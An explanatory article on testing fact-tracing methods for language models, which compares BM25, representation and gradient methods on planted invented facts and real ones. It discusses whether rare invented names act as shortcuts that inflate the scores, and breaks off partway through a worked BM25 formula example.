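# Invented names and template phrasing as shortcuts in tests of fact tracing

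## How planted facts are used to test fact tracing

Fact tracing is the task of finding the training documents from which a language model learned a particular fact. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, and nearly everything it can state about the world comes from its training documents. If a model completes "Marie Curie was born in" with "Warsaw", the goal is to identify the documents that made that answer likely. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) named the task and introduced its first quantitative benchmark. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) mentions practical uses such as copyright audits and investigations of misinformation, where someone needs to know whether a doubtful answer depends on one particular source.

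A tracing method starts from a query, which is a question or incomplete sentence together with its answer. It scores each training document for that query, and sorting the documents by score produces a ranking. To judge the ranking, researchers need to know which documents belong at the top, but they almost never know this for ordinary training data.

### Why real training data give no answer key

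The size of the training data is part of the trouble. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) counts 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct. Anyone can inspect this open model's data, but many developers keep theirs private.

Even a complete list of the pages that mention both Curie and Warsaw would not show where a model learned the fact. Dozens of articles may state the same fact in different words, and Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) point out in *FictionalQA* that a fact's occurrences in training data are hard to count. A model can also infer a fact it never read. Akyürek and colleagues give the example of Barack Obama's birth in Hawaii, which a model could work out from a sentence placing it in Honolulu.

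Models often don't learn a fact from a single document. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed training on partly trained versions of OLMo and inserted passages about invented subjects. One passage described the "Zorgon-Calidus government", the fortieth government of Mars. After each training step, they measured the probability the model gave to the right words. This probability jumped when the model trained on the passage and fell again as training continued on other text, so knowledge built up through many small gains, each partly lost. A model may have gone through this process hundreds of times for a natural fact, meaning a real fact stated in text that people wrote for other purposes.

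The direct experiment would be to delete a document, retrain the model and see whether its answer changes. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) calls this prohibitively expensive for large models and notes that even the approximations require hundreds of retraining runs.

### Planting a fact

Researchers therefore make their own answer key. They train the model on documents that state facts it has not learned, and they record which document states which fact. Akyürek and colleagues called this "novel fact injection" and applied it both to real facts that the model had got wrong and to invented ones. The invented ones are planted facts, which researchers put into the training data so that they know the source documents. The procedure now follows a fairly settled order.

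A test starts with an invented fact, which must not appear in the model's earlier training data. Li and colleagues had three language models write encyclopedia articles about people, places and organisations that do not exist. They then used a language model to remove articles whose titles seemed to refer to something real, which left 3,537. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) moved further from natural text in one of the two tasks in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They added new tokens, which no earlier text can contain, to the vocabulary of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. Each fact is that a certain new function always returns a certain new value.

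The next step is to write the supporting documents, which state the fact. Kirchenbauer and colleagues start from a short premise for an event, expand it into a sheet of names, places and details, and have OpenAI's GPT-4o turn the sheet into news articles, blog posts, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries and corporate documents. Yu and colleagues vary the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50. For the invented functions, they use seven genres, from tutorials to annotated test files, and an automatic check rejects any document that gives the wrong value.

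Many tests also add distractors, which are documents that resemble the query but do not state the fact. A query in the function task reads "The output of f(67) is", with a new token in place of f. Its distractors use exactly the same sentence pattern but name a different function. Li and colleagues write "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic, central name and much of its wording but remove or alter the details the questions are about.

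Then the researchers train the model. Yu and colleagues use fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a small collection, which takes little compute. Li and colleagues instead continue the general training of nine open models, with three passes over the invented articles, and hold back the test questions. Researchers can also plant facts during a full training run. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model whose training data included documents about 100 fictional events, adapted from the collection by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. The developers repeated some documents 10 times, others 100 or 1,000 times, and left one set out. They were studying memorization, and Chang, Park and colleagues planted facts to study learning, but the same design could be used to test tracing.

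Before tracing a fact, researchers have to check that the model learned it. Akyürek and colleagues focused on queries that the model failed before fine-tuning and answered correctly afterwards. On their made-up facts, accuracy rose from 0 to 81 percent. Yu and colleagues had to drop a case because the model had learned too little. Their other task teaches invented rules for sending objects to one of two queues, and models that saw a single document per rule answered 55 percent of the test questions correctly, where guessing gives 50. If a model hasn't learned a fact, a ranking of the documents that supposedly taught it can't be right or wrong, so the scores would be noise.

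The questions must also be impossible to answer without the planted fact. Kirchenbauer and colleagues asked GPT-4o each question twice, once with the invented document and once without it ("blind"). Their multiple-choice tests of accuracy use only the questions that GPT-4o could not answer blind. This excludes questions that can be answered from their wording or from general knowledge.

The tracing method then scores the training documents for each query, and the researchers compare the top-ranked documents with their record.

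### Three ways to rank documents

Most methods in these tests belong to one of three families. The oldest matches words. Its standard example is BM25, a search formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 doesn't use the model, so its ranking is the same whether or not the model learned the fact.

Another family of methods compares internal representations, the long lists of numbers a model produces as it processes text. Texts with similar content tend to get similar lists, so these methods rank documents by how close each one's list is to the query's. This does use the model, but similar lists are still no evidence that training on one of the texts changed anything.

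Gradient methods are meant to estimate that change. Training on a document adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in a direction that makes the document more probable. A gradient method uses a quantity called the gradient to compute this direction for the document and for the query with its answer. It gives a high score when the two directions are similar, because training on the document should then have made the answer more probable too. The score is approximate because most methods use the finished model or a few saved versions instead of following every step of training.

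Gradient methods are also much slower than BM25, a text search method. For 500 documents, BM25 took Yu and colleagues five seconds on an ordinary processor, while a job that ran three gradient methods took nearly three hours on a data-centre graphics chip. A gradient method is only worth running if it finds documents that a text search would miss, so nearly every comparison includes BM25.

### Scoring a ranking

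Suppose that a model has trained on three documents about the Zorgon-Calidus government, all stating that Mars underwent political reform under Zorgon. The query asks who led the reform, and a method returns this ranking:

| Rank | Document | States the fact? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Encyclopedia entry on the planet Mars | No |
| 2 | Planted document A | Yes |
| 3 | Planted document B | Yes |
| 4 | News report on an electoral reform | No |
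| 5 | Planted document C | Yes |

The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank of the first supporting document, here 1/2. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average over all queries. If a second query had a supporting document in first place, its reciprocal rank would be 1 and the MRR over the two queries would be 0.75. Documents ranked below the first supporting one don't affect the score, so it would be the same if documents B and C were around rank 5,000.

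Recall@k usually means the share of the supporting documents that appear in the top k results. In the example, Recall@3 is 2/3 and Recall@5 is 1. Yu and colleagues set k equal to the number of supporting documents, so a ranking scores 1 only if it places all of them above every other document.

Other papers use the same name for a more lenient measure. Li and colleagues count a query as a success if any valid source ranks in the top k, and *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) defines its Recall@10 in much the same way. The ranking above would score 1 at k = 3 under that rule, instead of 2/3.

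A method's score also depends on the number of competing documents. To save computation, Akyürek and colleagues scored only the supporting documents and up to 300 others for each query. They acknowledge that this can only raise a method's MRR compared with a search of the full collection.

### Stating a fact and changing a prediction

Both measures treat a document as correct when it states the fact. These are the documents needed to verify an answer, but finding out why the model gave that answer may require others. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues call the first aim "attribution" and the second "influence", where influence means the change in a model's prediction caused by training on a document.

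In one of their examples, their largest model correctly completed a sentence stating that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The passage that their gradient method ranked first is about a different Alemayehu, a professor of political science in California, and doesn't mention Shumye's death. It may well have helped anyway if the model predicted a likely place from the kind of name, which is how the researchers interpret such cases.

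Measuring a document's influence takes a training experiment. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues give the finished model one more training step on a retrieved document and record how much the probability of the answer changes. *TRAK* (2023), which introduced a gradient method of that name, instead removed the retrieved documents and retrained the model. Removing the documents the method selected lowered accuracy more than removing the documents that state the facts. Yu and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 50 real facts, and removing every document labelled as stating them lowered accuracy by only 9 percentage points. A list of the documents that state a natural fact can therefore be a poor guide to what produced the model's answer.

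The main attraction of planting is that it brings the two aims much closer together. The model can only have learned an invented fact from the documents that state it. The match is still imperfect. Other documents can make the right answer more likely by teaching the model what form an answer should take, and if fifty documents state a fact, the model may have learned it mostly from a few of them.

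A text search serves only the first aim. Liu and colleagues built OLMoTrace to find word-for-word matches between a model's output and its training data, and they warn users not to read the matches as causes of the output.

That warning applies especially to invented names. In a tracing test with a query about the Zorgon-Calidus government, the name would probably occur nowhere in the training data except the planted documents. A text search for it would retrieve all of them and earn a perfect MRR and perfect recall without running the model, even if the model had never trained on those documents. The name is then a shortcut, a cue that identifies the supporting documents without showing what the model learned from them. A search for "Curie" and "Warsaw" would be less precise because it would also return pages about streets, museums and university departments, many of which never mention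 where she was born.

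## Three views of what invented facts do to a tracing test

Researchers disagree about whether a tracing test is broken if a search for one strange name can earn a perfect score. Some think that wording shared between the query and the documents makes these tests too easy. Others answer that without invented facts, nobody would know which documents are the right ones, and that whoever invents a fact can also decide how much wording its documents share with the query. Still others consider shared wording part of what it means to state a fact. Several papers support more than one of these positions.

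### Shared wording makes the tests too easy

Li and colleagues make this case most directly. They consider an auditor who wants to know which document supplied an answer and has time to read only a short list of candidates. If the question, the answer and the source share "rare names or distinctive phrases", a method can get the right document onto that list just by comparing wording. Methods that compare representations of texts can also benefit from this overlap, even without looking for exact matches.

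They argue that a score obtained this way may not hold up where auditors most need it. People ask about things indirectly, wrap questions in role-play or surround them with irrelevant text, and the model may answer in a few words of its own. For example, a user might ask when the fortieth government of Mars took office, and the model might reply with just a year. The name Zorgon-Calidus then appears in neither the question nor the answer, so a method that relied on it no longer has its best clue.

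An article can also have the right name, topic and style without supporting the answer, because it lacks the one detail the question asks for. In a test where every article about the named subject contains that detail, a method that only matches the subject gets the same score as one that finds the supporting detail.

Li and colleagues still use invented facts, because they too want to know the source for certain. They object to the wording that links an answer to its source, and they try to weaken that link with paraphrases, disguised questions and anti-documents.

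Jiao and colleagues make a related criticism of the tests by Akyürek and colleagues and by Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, which are built on real facts and use sentences from Wikipedia abstracts. Each fact is stored as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Carleton College, country, USA. Software matches supporting sentences to this record, and the query is a template filled in from the same record. The query and a supporting sentence are therefore very likely to share at least one name. Jiao and colleagues say that BM25 and methods that compare internal representations do well by exploiting this overlap, which makes the comparison with gradient methods unfair.

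Their evidence for the charge is that BM25 ranked the supporting sentences better than a gradient method did on the older real-fact test, but the gradient method's top-ranked training examples affected the model's answers more when they were removed and the model was retrained. They concluded that the test was rewarding the wrong thing, and built a new one from altered facts, in which one real name consistently replaces another.

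If they are right, overlap can distort a test even when the names are real and common. Invented names could make this problem worse or change it little, but the argument doesn't establish which.

### Only invented facts have a known source

Akyürek and colleagues had already defended invented facts in 2022, starting from the problems with real ones. It is hard to decide whether a model knew a real fact before the experiment. They ask, for instance, whether a model that produces a statement with 10 percent probability should count as knowing it. If the model was already close to producing the answer, fine-tuning on the supporting documents teaches it very little. A gradient method may then be correct to give those documents low scores, but the test will count those scores as errors.

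They call this problem saturation. A related problem is that the model has probably read many similar sentences in its earlier training, so each document has only a small share of the influence. BM25 has neither problem because it doesn't use the model. Testing with real facts can therefore put gradient methods at a disadvantage for reasons that have little to do with their quality. If the test uses made-up entities linked at random, the model doesn't know the facts beforehand and can't infer them from other facts.

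Akyürek and colleagues also regard overlap as a problem of real text that invention can reduce. Test builders can't choose how existing articles refer to Marie Curie, but they can write an invented entity's name in several ways, called surface forms, so that a document uses Roman numerals where the query uses Arabic ones. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who worry about rare names in this kind of test, but both can be right. An invented name makes the relevant documents easy to identify if they spell it as the query does, and test builders choose the spelling.

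Yu and colleagues also argue that invented facts give researchers more experimental control. BM25 beats gradient methods in some published tests and trails them in others, but those tests differ in their training text, queries and tasks, so nobody can tell which difference is responsible. With invented facts, researchers can keep the training procedure fixed and change one property at a time, which is rarely possible with natural text. For example, they can vary the number of documents per fact or the presence of distractors.

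All of this depends on the planted documents being the only source of the answer, and a memorization experiment by Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggests they may not be. They trained a model on documents about some of their invented events and withheld all documents about the others. The model's answers improved for both groups, though slightly less for the withheld events. General knowledge probably doesn't explain this, because GPT-4o couldn't answer the questions without seeing the documents, and training on ordinary web text alone brought no such improvement.

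The model had evidently learned something from the invented documents beyond their own facts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suspect that documents about different events overlap more than intended, and they can't separate what the model learned about facts from what it learned about style. In a tracing test, the answer key for one event would omit documents about other events, even though those documents had also made the right answer more likely.

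Yu and colleagues defend invented facts as the way to get an unambiguous answer key, but they also attribute BM25's strong results on their own data to the unique function names and distinctive words in their rules. They list those results among the limitations of their work and ask for future datasets in which overlap "is not a reliable shortcut". In their discussion of the experiments, however, they treat the same results as evidence against gradient methods, arguing that these methods miss a link between query and document that is plain in the text.

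These two readings conflict, because a method is not at fault for missing a name that is only a shortcut, while BM25 can legitimately match a name that is part of the evidence. They can be partly reconciled. A document can hardly teach a model what a new function returns without mentioning the function, so a good gradient method should find the documents that mention it, and a low score is a real failure. A high score is less informative, because a method could reach it without detecting any learning.

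### Overlap belongs to the task

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues accept that a query about a fact shares words with the documents that state it. A sentence that gives Marie Curie's birthplace will nearly always contain her name and the name of the city. They describe the search for documents that state a fact as "highly lexical" and well suited to BM25. On this view, text search should score well, and it suits a user who wants to verify an answer, but it would be a mistake to read its score as a measure of influence.

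Their experiments use only real facts, but the same reasoning would make an invented name in a planted fact an extreme case of something normal. Documents about a subject name that subject, and some names are rarer than others.

A document can be influential without stating the fact, like the passage about the other Alemayehu, or even sharing a name with the query. Another of their queries asks whom Disneyland is named after. Their gradient method ranked first a passage saying that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw, an early settler. A search for "Disneyland" would not find this passage, but it could have taught the model that a place named after someone tends to contain that person's name. *TRAK* similarly suggests that a model might learn from a sentence about Bulgaria and Bulgarians to call a person from Korea "Korean".

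*TRAK* makes the same distinction between support and influence, calling them "fact tracing" and "behavior tracing". But it also attributes its method's low ranking score to the test itself, which is close to the complaint by Jiao and colleagues.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues are more willing to blame the method. Some passages it ranked first look like plain errors, such as a blurb for a podcast about comics in response to a query about the city where Cadillac was formed. They also found that the influential passages were more likely to state the fact as models grew and trained for longer, so the gap between the two aims may narrow.

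Much of the dispute is over how to interpret one pattern. Text search is better at finding documents that state a real fact, and gradient methods are better at finding those that change the model's answer. Jiao and colleagues see this as a reason to build a test on which the two measures agree. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues think it mainly shows that there are two tasks. Akyürek and colleagues measured only how well each method ranked the documents that state the fact. They expected a method meant to trace a prediction back to its data to find the documents that taught the fact, so they took the lead of BM25, a text search method, as a sign of how much gradient methods could still improve.

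Li and colleagues accept the distinction between support and cause, and warn against inferring causation from a high rank. But they would not agree that text search is enough to find support. A text usually has to share names with the query to state the fact. Sharing real names such as Curie and Warsaw is seldom sufficient, but sharing a planted name can be almost sufficient. The argument that overlap is a normal part of the task is therefore weaker for invented names than for real ones.

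### Four questions that divide the views

The views lead to different expectations on four points, all of which experiments can address.

1. Do methods score higher on planted facts than on natural ones? If invented names give the documents away, text search at least should do better on planted facts. Akyürek and colleagues designed their invented names to have the opposite effect. If overlap simply belongs to the task, text search should do well on both.

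2. Does a rare name help word matching and gradient methods equally? If it does, all the scores may be too high while the order of the methods is still right. If it helps one family more, the comparison itself is distorted. BM25 gives rare words extra weight by design, but it isn't obvious that gradients do anything comparable.

3. Does phrasing matter apart from names? Li and colleagues blame distinctive phrases as well as rare names, and changing the names would achieve little if a repeated sentence pattern were enough to identify the documents. The Gerlaw passage complicates matters, because there the shared pattern may be the very thing that influenced the model.

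4. Does redesigning a test remove the shortcut or replace it? Alternative spellings, altered facts and anti-documents each take away a particular clue. The people or models that write the new documents may leave another one behind, such as a regular difference in style between the true sources and the decoys, and a method could then score well by picking up on that.

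## Do methods score higher on invented facts than on real ones?

Two groups of researchers have tested tracing methods on both invented and real facts, and BM25 scored higher on the invented ones in both studies. The results for gradient methods conflict. Akyürek and colleagues found that a gradient method scored well below BM25 on real facts but perfectly on invented ones. Yu and colleagues found that standard gradient methods did better or worse on invented facts depending on the task. Both groups also changed a great deal besides the names, so neither comparison shows the effect of the invented names alone.

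### The 2022 comparison

Akyürek and colleagues built their benchmark, FTRACE, in two halves. The half with real facts, FTRACE-TREx, takes its Wikipedia sentences and their fact records from an existing dataset, TREx. The researchers made 1.56 million training examples by blanking out one name at a time, and trained the model to fill the gap. The template queries, such as "Mishal Husain works for" followed by a gap for "BBC", come from another dataset, LAMA.

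FTRACE-Synth, the invented half, contains 5,000 made-up entities identified by numbers. Each has four surface forms, so the fourth entity appears as "4-entity", "entity-4", "IV-entity" and "entity-IV". The dataset links these entities at random using 37 relations from TREx, such as being born in a place or working for an employer, and adds a second wording for each relation. One query is about where entity-3300 was written, and the answer is entity-CMXCVII. Each training example contains only two such facts, side by side. Pairing 50,000 facts in different ways and blanking out different names produced 3.19 million examples.

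They fine-tuned mT5-base, a 580-million-parameter model trained to fill gaps in text, on each half. They then sampled sets of 200 queries from the facts the model had newly learned, meaning that the right answer was not among its top three guesses before fine-tuning and came first afterwards.

The gradient method was TracIn, which compares the gradients of the document and the query in several saved versions of the model and sums the results. For real facts, the researchers tried TracIn on versions saved during fine-tuning and on versions from mT5's original training. They extensively tuned TracIn and the method that compares internal representations, but left BM25 at its default settings.

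| Method | Real facts: MRR | Real facts: Recall@10 | Invented facts: MRR | Invented facts: Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.776 | 0.609 | 0.877 | 0.042 |
| TracIn, versions from fine-tuning | 0.486 | 0.560 | 1.000 | 0.080 |
| TracIn, versions from original training | 0.624 | 0.575 | not tested | not tested |
| Internal representations, fine-tuned model | 0.643 | 0.579 | 0.996 | 0.078 |

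Every method had a higher MRR on the invented facts than on the real ones, and the ranking of the methods reversed. TracIn placed a supporting document first for every invented query. BM25's MRR rose by 0.10, even though the alternative spellings were meant to make word matching harder.

Recall@10 seems to fall sharply on the invented facts, but only because each one has so many supporting documents. Ten results could cover only about 8 percent of the documents that state the fact, even though TracIn's top ten were 99.5 percent correct. BM25's were 52 percent correct. Recall@10 can therefore rank the methods within one half of FTRACE, but it can't show whether a method did better on invented facts than on real ones.

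### What changed besides the names

The two halves differ in several ways that could raise or lower the scores.

| Difference | Real facts | Invented facts | Likely effect on the invented-fact scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling of names | Often the same in query and document | Four forms per name | Lowers BM25 |
| Earlier knowledge | The model had read Wikipedia | None | Raises gradient methods |
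| Clues from other facts | A name may suggest a nationality or language | Links are random | Raises gradient methods |
| Supporting sentences per query | Usually far fewer | At least 62 | Raises every method's MRR |
| Other text in the example | A natural sentence, often with several facts | One other fact | Probably raises all methods |
| Answer key | Partly automatic, with some errors | Exact by construction | Raises all methods |

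Of the differences between real and invented facts, Akyürek and colleagues most stress that the model may already know the real ones, which causes the saturation problem. Yu and colleagues derive a formula showing that, under the usual training loss, the gradient for a word contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. This factor falls from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.01 at p = 0.99. Testing newly learned facts reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a fact counts as new even if the model ranked its answer fourth before fine-tuning.

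There is reason to doubt that earlier knowledge explains most of the gap. Akyürek and colleagues also tested real facts that mT5 had learned in its original training, for which fine-tuning should leave the weakest signal. Using model versions from fine-tuning, TracIn reached an MRR of 0.642 on these facts, compared with 0.486 on the newly learned ones. The researchers caution against comparing the two scores directly, because the facts learned earlier had about 2.5 times as many supporting documents. In a later experiment, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues split their real facts by whether the model answered correctly. Their gradient method scored slightly lower on the facts the model knew (an MRR of 0.358) than on those it didn't (0.379).

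The number of supporting documents may affect scores more than the reported counts suggest. Akyürek and colleagues count 62 supporting examples for each invented fact, but their precision and recall scores imply about twice as many per query. They report an average of 83 for real facts, but that counts the same sentence several times with different gaps, while the ranking treats it as one. Most real facts must have had fewer than about 60 supporting sentences, because otherwise BM25 could not have found 61 percent of the supporting sentences with ten results. A method is more likely to rank a correct document near the top when there are many of them, and MRR depends only on the highest-ranked one.

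A deliberately crude rule, which gives the same score to every document containing the right answer and ignores everything else, had an MRR of 0.145 on real facts and 0.365 on invented ones. Some of that increase may come from rare names, since each invented entity appears in only about ten facts, and having its name as the answer narrows the search considerably.

### Upper bounds and exact scores

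The reversal also depends on how many documents each method had to rank. Each query's limited candidate set consisted of the supporting documents, BM25's top 100 results, 100 random documents with the same answer and 100 other random documents.

This candidate set contains all of BM25's top results, so BM25's scores are the same as in a search of the full collection. TracIn's scores are only upper bounds. BM25's higher MRR on real facts would therefore hold in a full search, but TracIn's lead on invented facts might not, because its perfect score came from ranking only a few hundred of the 3.19 million documents.

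A score measured against a few hundred candidates can fall a long way in a full search. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues tested TRAK on real facts and measured an MRR of 0.401 with about 300 competing sentences per query, but only 0.001 when TRAK searched 19.6 million sentences. They trace most of the failure to two details of TRAK's formula, one of which is that it doesn't scale gradients to equal length. TracIn did scale them in the 2022 experiments, and a variant close to that method reached 0.300 in the full search. TracIn might therefore have kept much of its lead on the invented facts in a full search, but nobody has measured this.

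### Real facts in larger tests

Later experiments confirm BM25's lead on real facts, and some show a much wider gap. Jiao and colleagues reran the real-fact half of FTRACE on three open models: Pythia-1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. They chose 285 facts and fine-tuned the models on ten supporting examples for each, plus 5,000 unrelated examples. These models generate text from left to right, so the researchers turned each sentence with a gap into an instruction to fill in the blank.

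BM25's Recall@50 was 0.78, 0.86 and 0.87 in the tests of the three models. Gradient similarity, which compares the directions of the document and query gradients, reached 0.23, 0.13 and 0.26. None of the other gradient methods exceeded 0.18. In the 2022 results, TracIn's Recall@10 on real facts was only slightly below BM25's. The models and the gradient methods differ between the two experiments, and TracIn ranked only a few hundred candidates, so the cause of the wider gap is unclear.

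Gradient similarity overtook BM25 in the test that Jiao and colleagues built from altered facts, even though every name in the test was real. The order of the methods can therefore reverse without invented names. Changing which words the query and its supporting documents share may be enough.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues searched a far larger collection, the 365 million web passages in C4. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on it and traced 5,415 real facts through the whole collection. Their gradient method, TrackStar, scales gradients to equal length and gives less weight to the parts that all the queries share, such as those produced by the sentence pattern. They compared it with BM25 and with Gecko, a separate Google model that represents texts so that a search can match them by meaning.

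| Method | MRR | Recall@10 | Average rise in the answer's probability after one training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 0.845 | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 0.826 | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 0.515 | 2.11% |

Here Recall@10 is the share of queries with at least one supporting passage in the top ten. The passages in C4 were unlabelled, so the researchers used another language model to judge whether a passage supported the fact. When they checked by hand, 13 percent of the model's positive judgements and 11 percent of its negative ones were wrong. Errors of that size are very unlikely to explain why BM25's MRR was twice TrackStar's.

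The order is reversed in the last column, where a training step on one of TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer about 2.5 times as much as a step on one of BM25's. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's selections produced an average rise of 0.90 percent, compared with 0.52 percent for the sentences labelled as stating the fact.

Like the passage about the other Alemayehu, many of TrackStar's selections reinforce the model's predictions about a name or a type of relation. Sixty-two percent of its top passages contained at least part of the answer. Some others gave an indirect clue. For the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, from which a model could guess Dutch.

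A retrieval test counts such indirect help as an error. The links in FTRACE-Synth are random, so there are no such associations to learn. A document therefore has fewer ways to influence an answer without stating it, and a gradient method could score higher for that reason. The same would be true with ordinary names, as long as the links were still random.

### Checking that the model used the supporting sentences

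An answer key for real facts may list documents that did little to teach the model the answer. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tried to avoid this by training small models from scratch, so that no earlier knowledge could interfere. For each corpus, they trained one model on the full text and another on a copy without the sentences that name both entities of a fact. They also removed sentences naming only one of the entities if it was fairly rare. They then traced only the facts that the first model had learned and the second had not, which left 52 facts from Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and 261 from Wikipedia.

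Gradient methods still found few sentences that name both entities. At best, 35 percent of their top ten results named both on Common Corpus, and 26 percent did on Wikipedia. A closer analysis of one gradient method on Wikipedia found that 66 percent of its top results named only one of the entities. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, such a sentence might mention Paris but not France.

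BM25 also did badly in this experiment, but the scoring put it at an unusual disadvantage. Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted each document's score for a false statement from its score for the true one. If the two statements are "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the match on "Paris" cancels out, and only matches on "France" and "Germany" affect the result. BM25 improved substantially when they ranked documents by the true statement alone.

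The selection of facts is also noisy. On Wikipedia, 261 answers went from right to wrong when the researchers removed the sentences, but accuracy across all 3,221 facts fell by only 3.2 percentage points, or about 100 facts, so roughly 160 other answers went from wrong to right. Some of the 261 answers probably changed for reasons unrelated to the missing sentences, and for those the answer key would be wrong. Even so, the low scores suggest that earlier knowledge is not the only reason gradient methods struggle with real facts.

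### A second comparison with the opposite result

Yu and colleagues tested BM25 and several gradient methods on their invented functions and routing rules, and on 50 real facts from FTRACE. The table includes three of the gradient methods in their standard form. Grad-Dot multiplies the two gradients directly, while EK-FAC first corrects for how the gradients of different parameters vary together. The invented tests used 50 facts with ten documents each, and the score is the share of supporting documents ranked in the top ten. For real facts, each method selected as many training examples as there were supporting ones in total, and the score is the share of a fact's supporting examples that the method selected, averaged across facts.

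| Method | Invented functions | Invented functions with distractors | Invented routing rules | Real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| EK-FAC | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| TRAK | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

BM25 again did better on invented facts, and this time it also beat every gradient method on them. This reverses the result on FTRACE-Synth, although both sets of facts are entirely fictitious. One difference is that Akyürek and colleagues varied the spelling of each name, while Yu and colleagues gave each function a single new token that appears in both the query and its documents. Another is that a supporting document for an invented function is about 250 tokens long, while an FTRACE-Synth example is a pair of short statements.

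The gradient methods show no consistent benefit from invented facts. All three scored higher on the plain function task than on real facts, but their scores fell to almost zero when the task included distractors. Only EK-FAC scored higher on the routing rules than on real facts.

The scores of Grad-Dot and EK-FAC also depend heavily on the scoring formula. Yu and colleagues tried a version that keeps confidently predicted words from dropping out of the gradient and counts only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. With this change, Grad-Dot's recall on the plain function task rose from 0.12 to 1.00, and it was also 1.00 with distractors. On real facts, its share of supporting examples rose only from 0.08 to 0.18. EK-FAC reached 1.00 on both function tasks and 0.70 on the routing rules, but 0.28 on real facts. With the modified formula, both methods scored higher on every invented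 task than on real facts.

Three other differences between the tests could each have lowered the scores on real facts, including BM25's. The methods searched 500 or 1,000 documents for the invented facts and 1.56 million for the real ones, so a random ranking would find 1 or 2 percent of the supporting documents in the invented tests and almost none in the real one. The invented tests used Qwen3.5-4B, while the real one used a small version of mT5. Each real fact also had about 230 supporting examples instead of ten.

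### A test that changed only the names

A cleaner experiment would copy one set of natural documents and change only the names. One copy might give each person a different ordinary name, and another might use invented strings, with the same replacements made in the queries. Researchers would train a separate model on each copy and compare every method's scores across the copies. The people would have to be absent from the model's earlier training data, or the models would have to be trained from scratch. Otherwise, replacing a famous name would also remove the effect of earlier training on facts about that person.

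None of the fact-tracing tests above makes this change alone, and there may be no published test that does. Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021) used the idea for reading comprehension in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*. They replaced the names in passages and questions with other names from the same test, common names or arbitrary strings, to see whether a model would make more mistakes when only the name had changed. Two models with similar accuracy on the original passages differed in how accurate they were on the renamed ones. The experiment changed only the test passages, not the training data, so it can't show how names affect tracing, but the same replacements would work on training documents.

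### What the comparisons support

BM25 scores higher on invented facts than on real ones, which fits the suspicion that invented facts are easier to trace. The increase is moderate because BM25 already does well on real facts. Its score rose from 0.78 to 0.88 in FTRACE and from 0.76 to 1.00 in the tests by Yu and colleagues. The invented name always had the same form in the tests with the larger rise, as we would expect if BM25 were using the name to find the documents. But BM25 also had a much smaller collection to search in those tests, which could explain some or all of the increase. Whatever the cause, a perfect BM25 score on invented facts is a poor guide to how it would do on real ones.

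The comparisons don't show that gradient methods generally score higher or lower on invented facts than on real ones. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, the standard methods often missed the right documents even when a name occurred only in those documents. But TracIn's perfect score on FTRACE-Synth shows that a gradient method can do very well on invented facts, at least when it has few documents to rank. Low retrieval scores on real facts are partly due to passages that influenced the answer without stating it, so the difference between scores on real and invented facts doesn't measure how much an invented name helps.

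## Does an unusual name give word matching an advantage?

No fact-tracing experiment has changed the names alone, but BM25 is simple enough that we can work out by hand how a name affects its ranking. An unusual name adds a lot to the score of every document that contains it. This improves the ranking only if those documents state the fact, and many documents that contain a real name, even a very rare one, don't state it.

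### How BM25 scores a document

BM25 ignores word order. It checks which of the query's words occur in a document and adds up their contributions. Each word contributes

w × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L / A))

Here w is the word's rarity weight, f is the number of times it occurs in the document, L is the document's length and A is the average document length in the collection. k controls the effect of repetition, and b controls the effect of length. Common values are k = 1.5 and b = 0.75, which *Improving BM25 Code Retrieval Under Fixed Generic Tokenization* (Radha and Goktas, 2026) uses in its experiments on searching program code.

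The rarity weight is

w = ln((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. For a collection of a million documents, it gives these values:

| Documents containing the word | Example | Rarity weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | An invented name | 12.1 |
| 50 | An obscure real name | 9.9 |
| 5,000 | A well-known name | 5.3 |
| 300,000 | A word from the query's template | 0.85 |

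Because of the logarithm, the weights differ much less than the counts. The invented name is a thousand times rarer than the well-known one but has only a little more than twice its weight. A word found in more than half of the documents would get a negative weight, and many search programs adjust the formula to prevent this.

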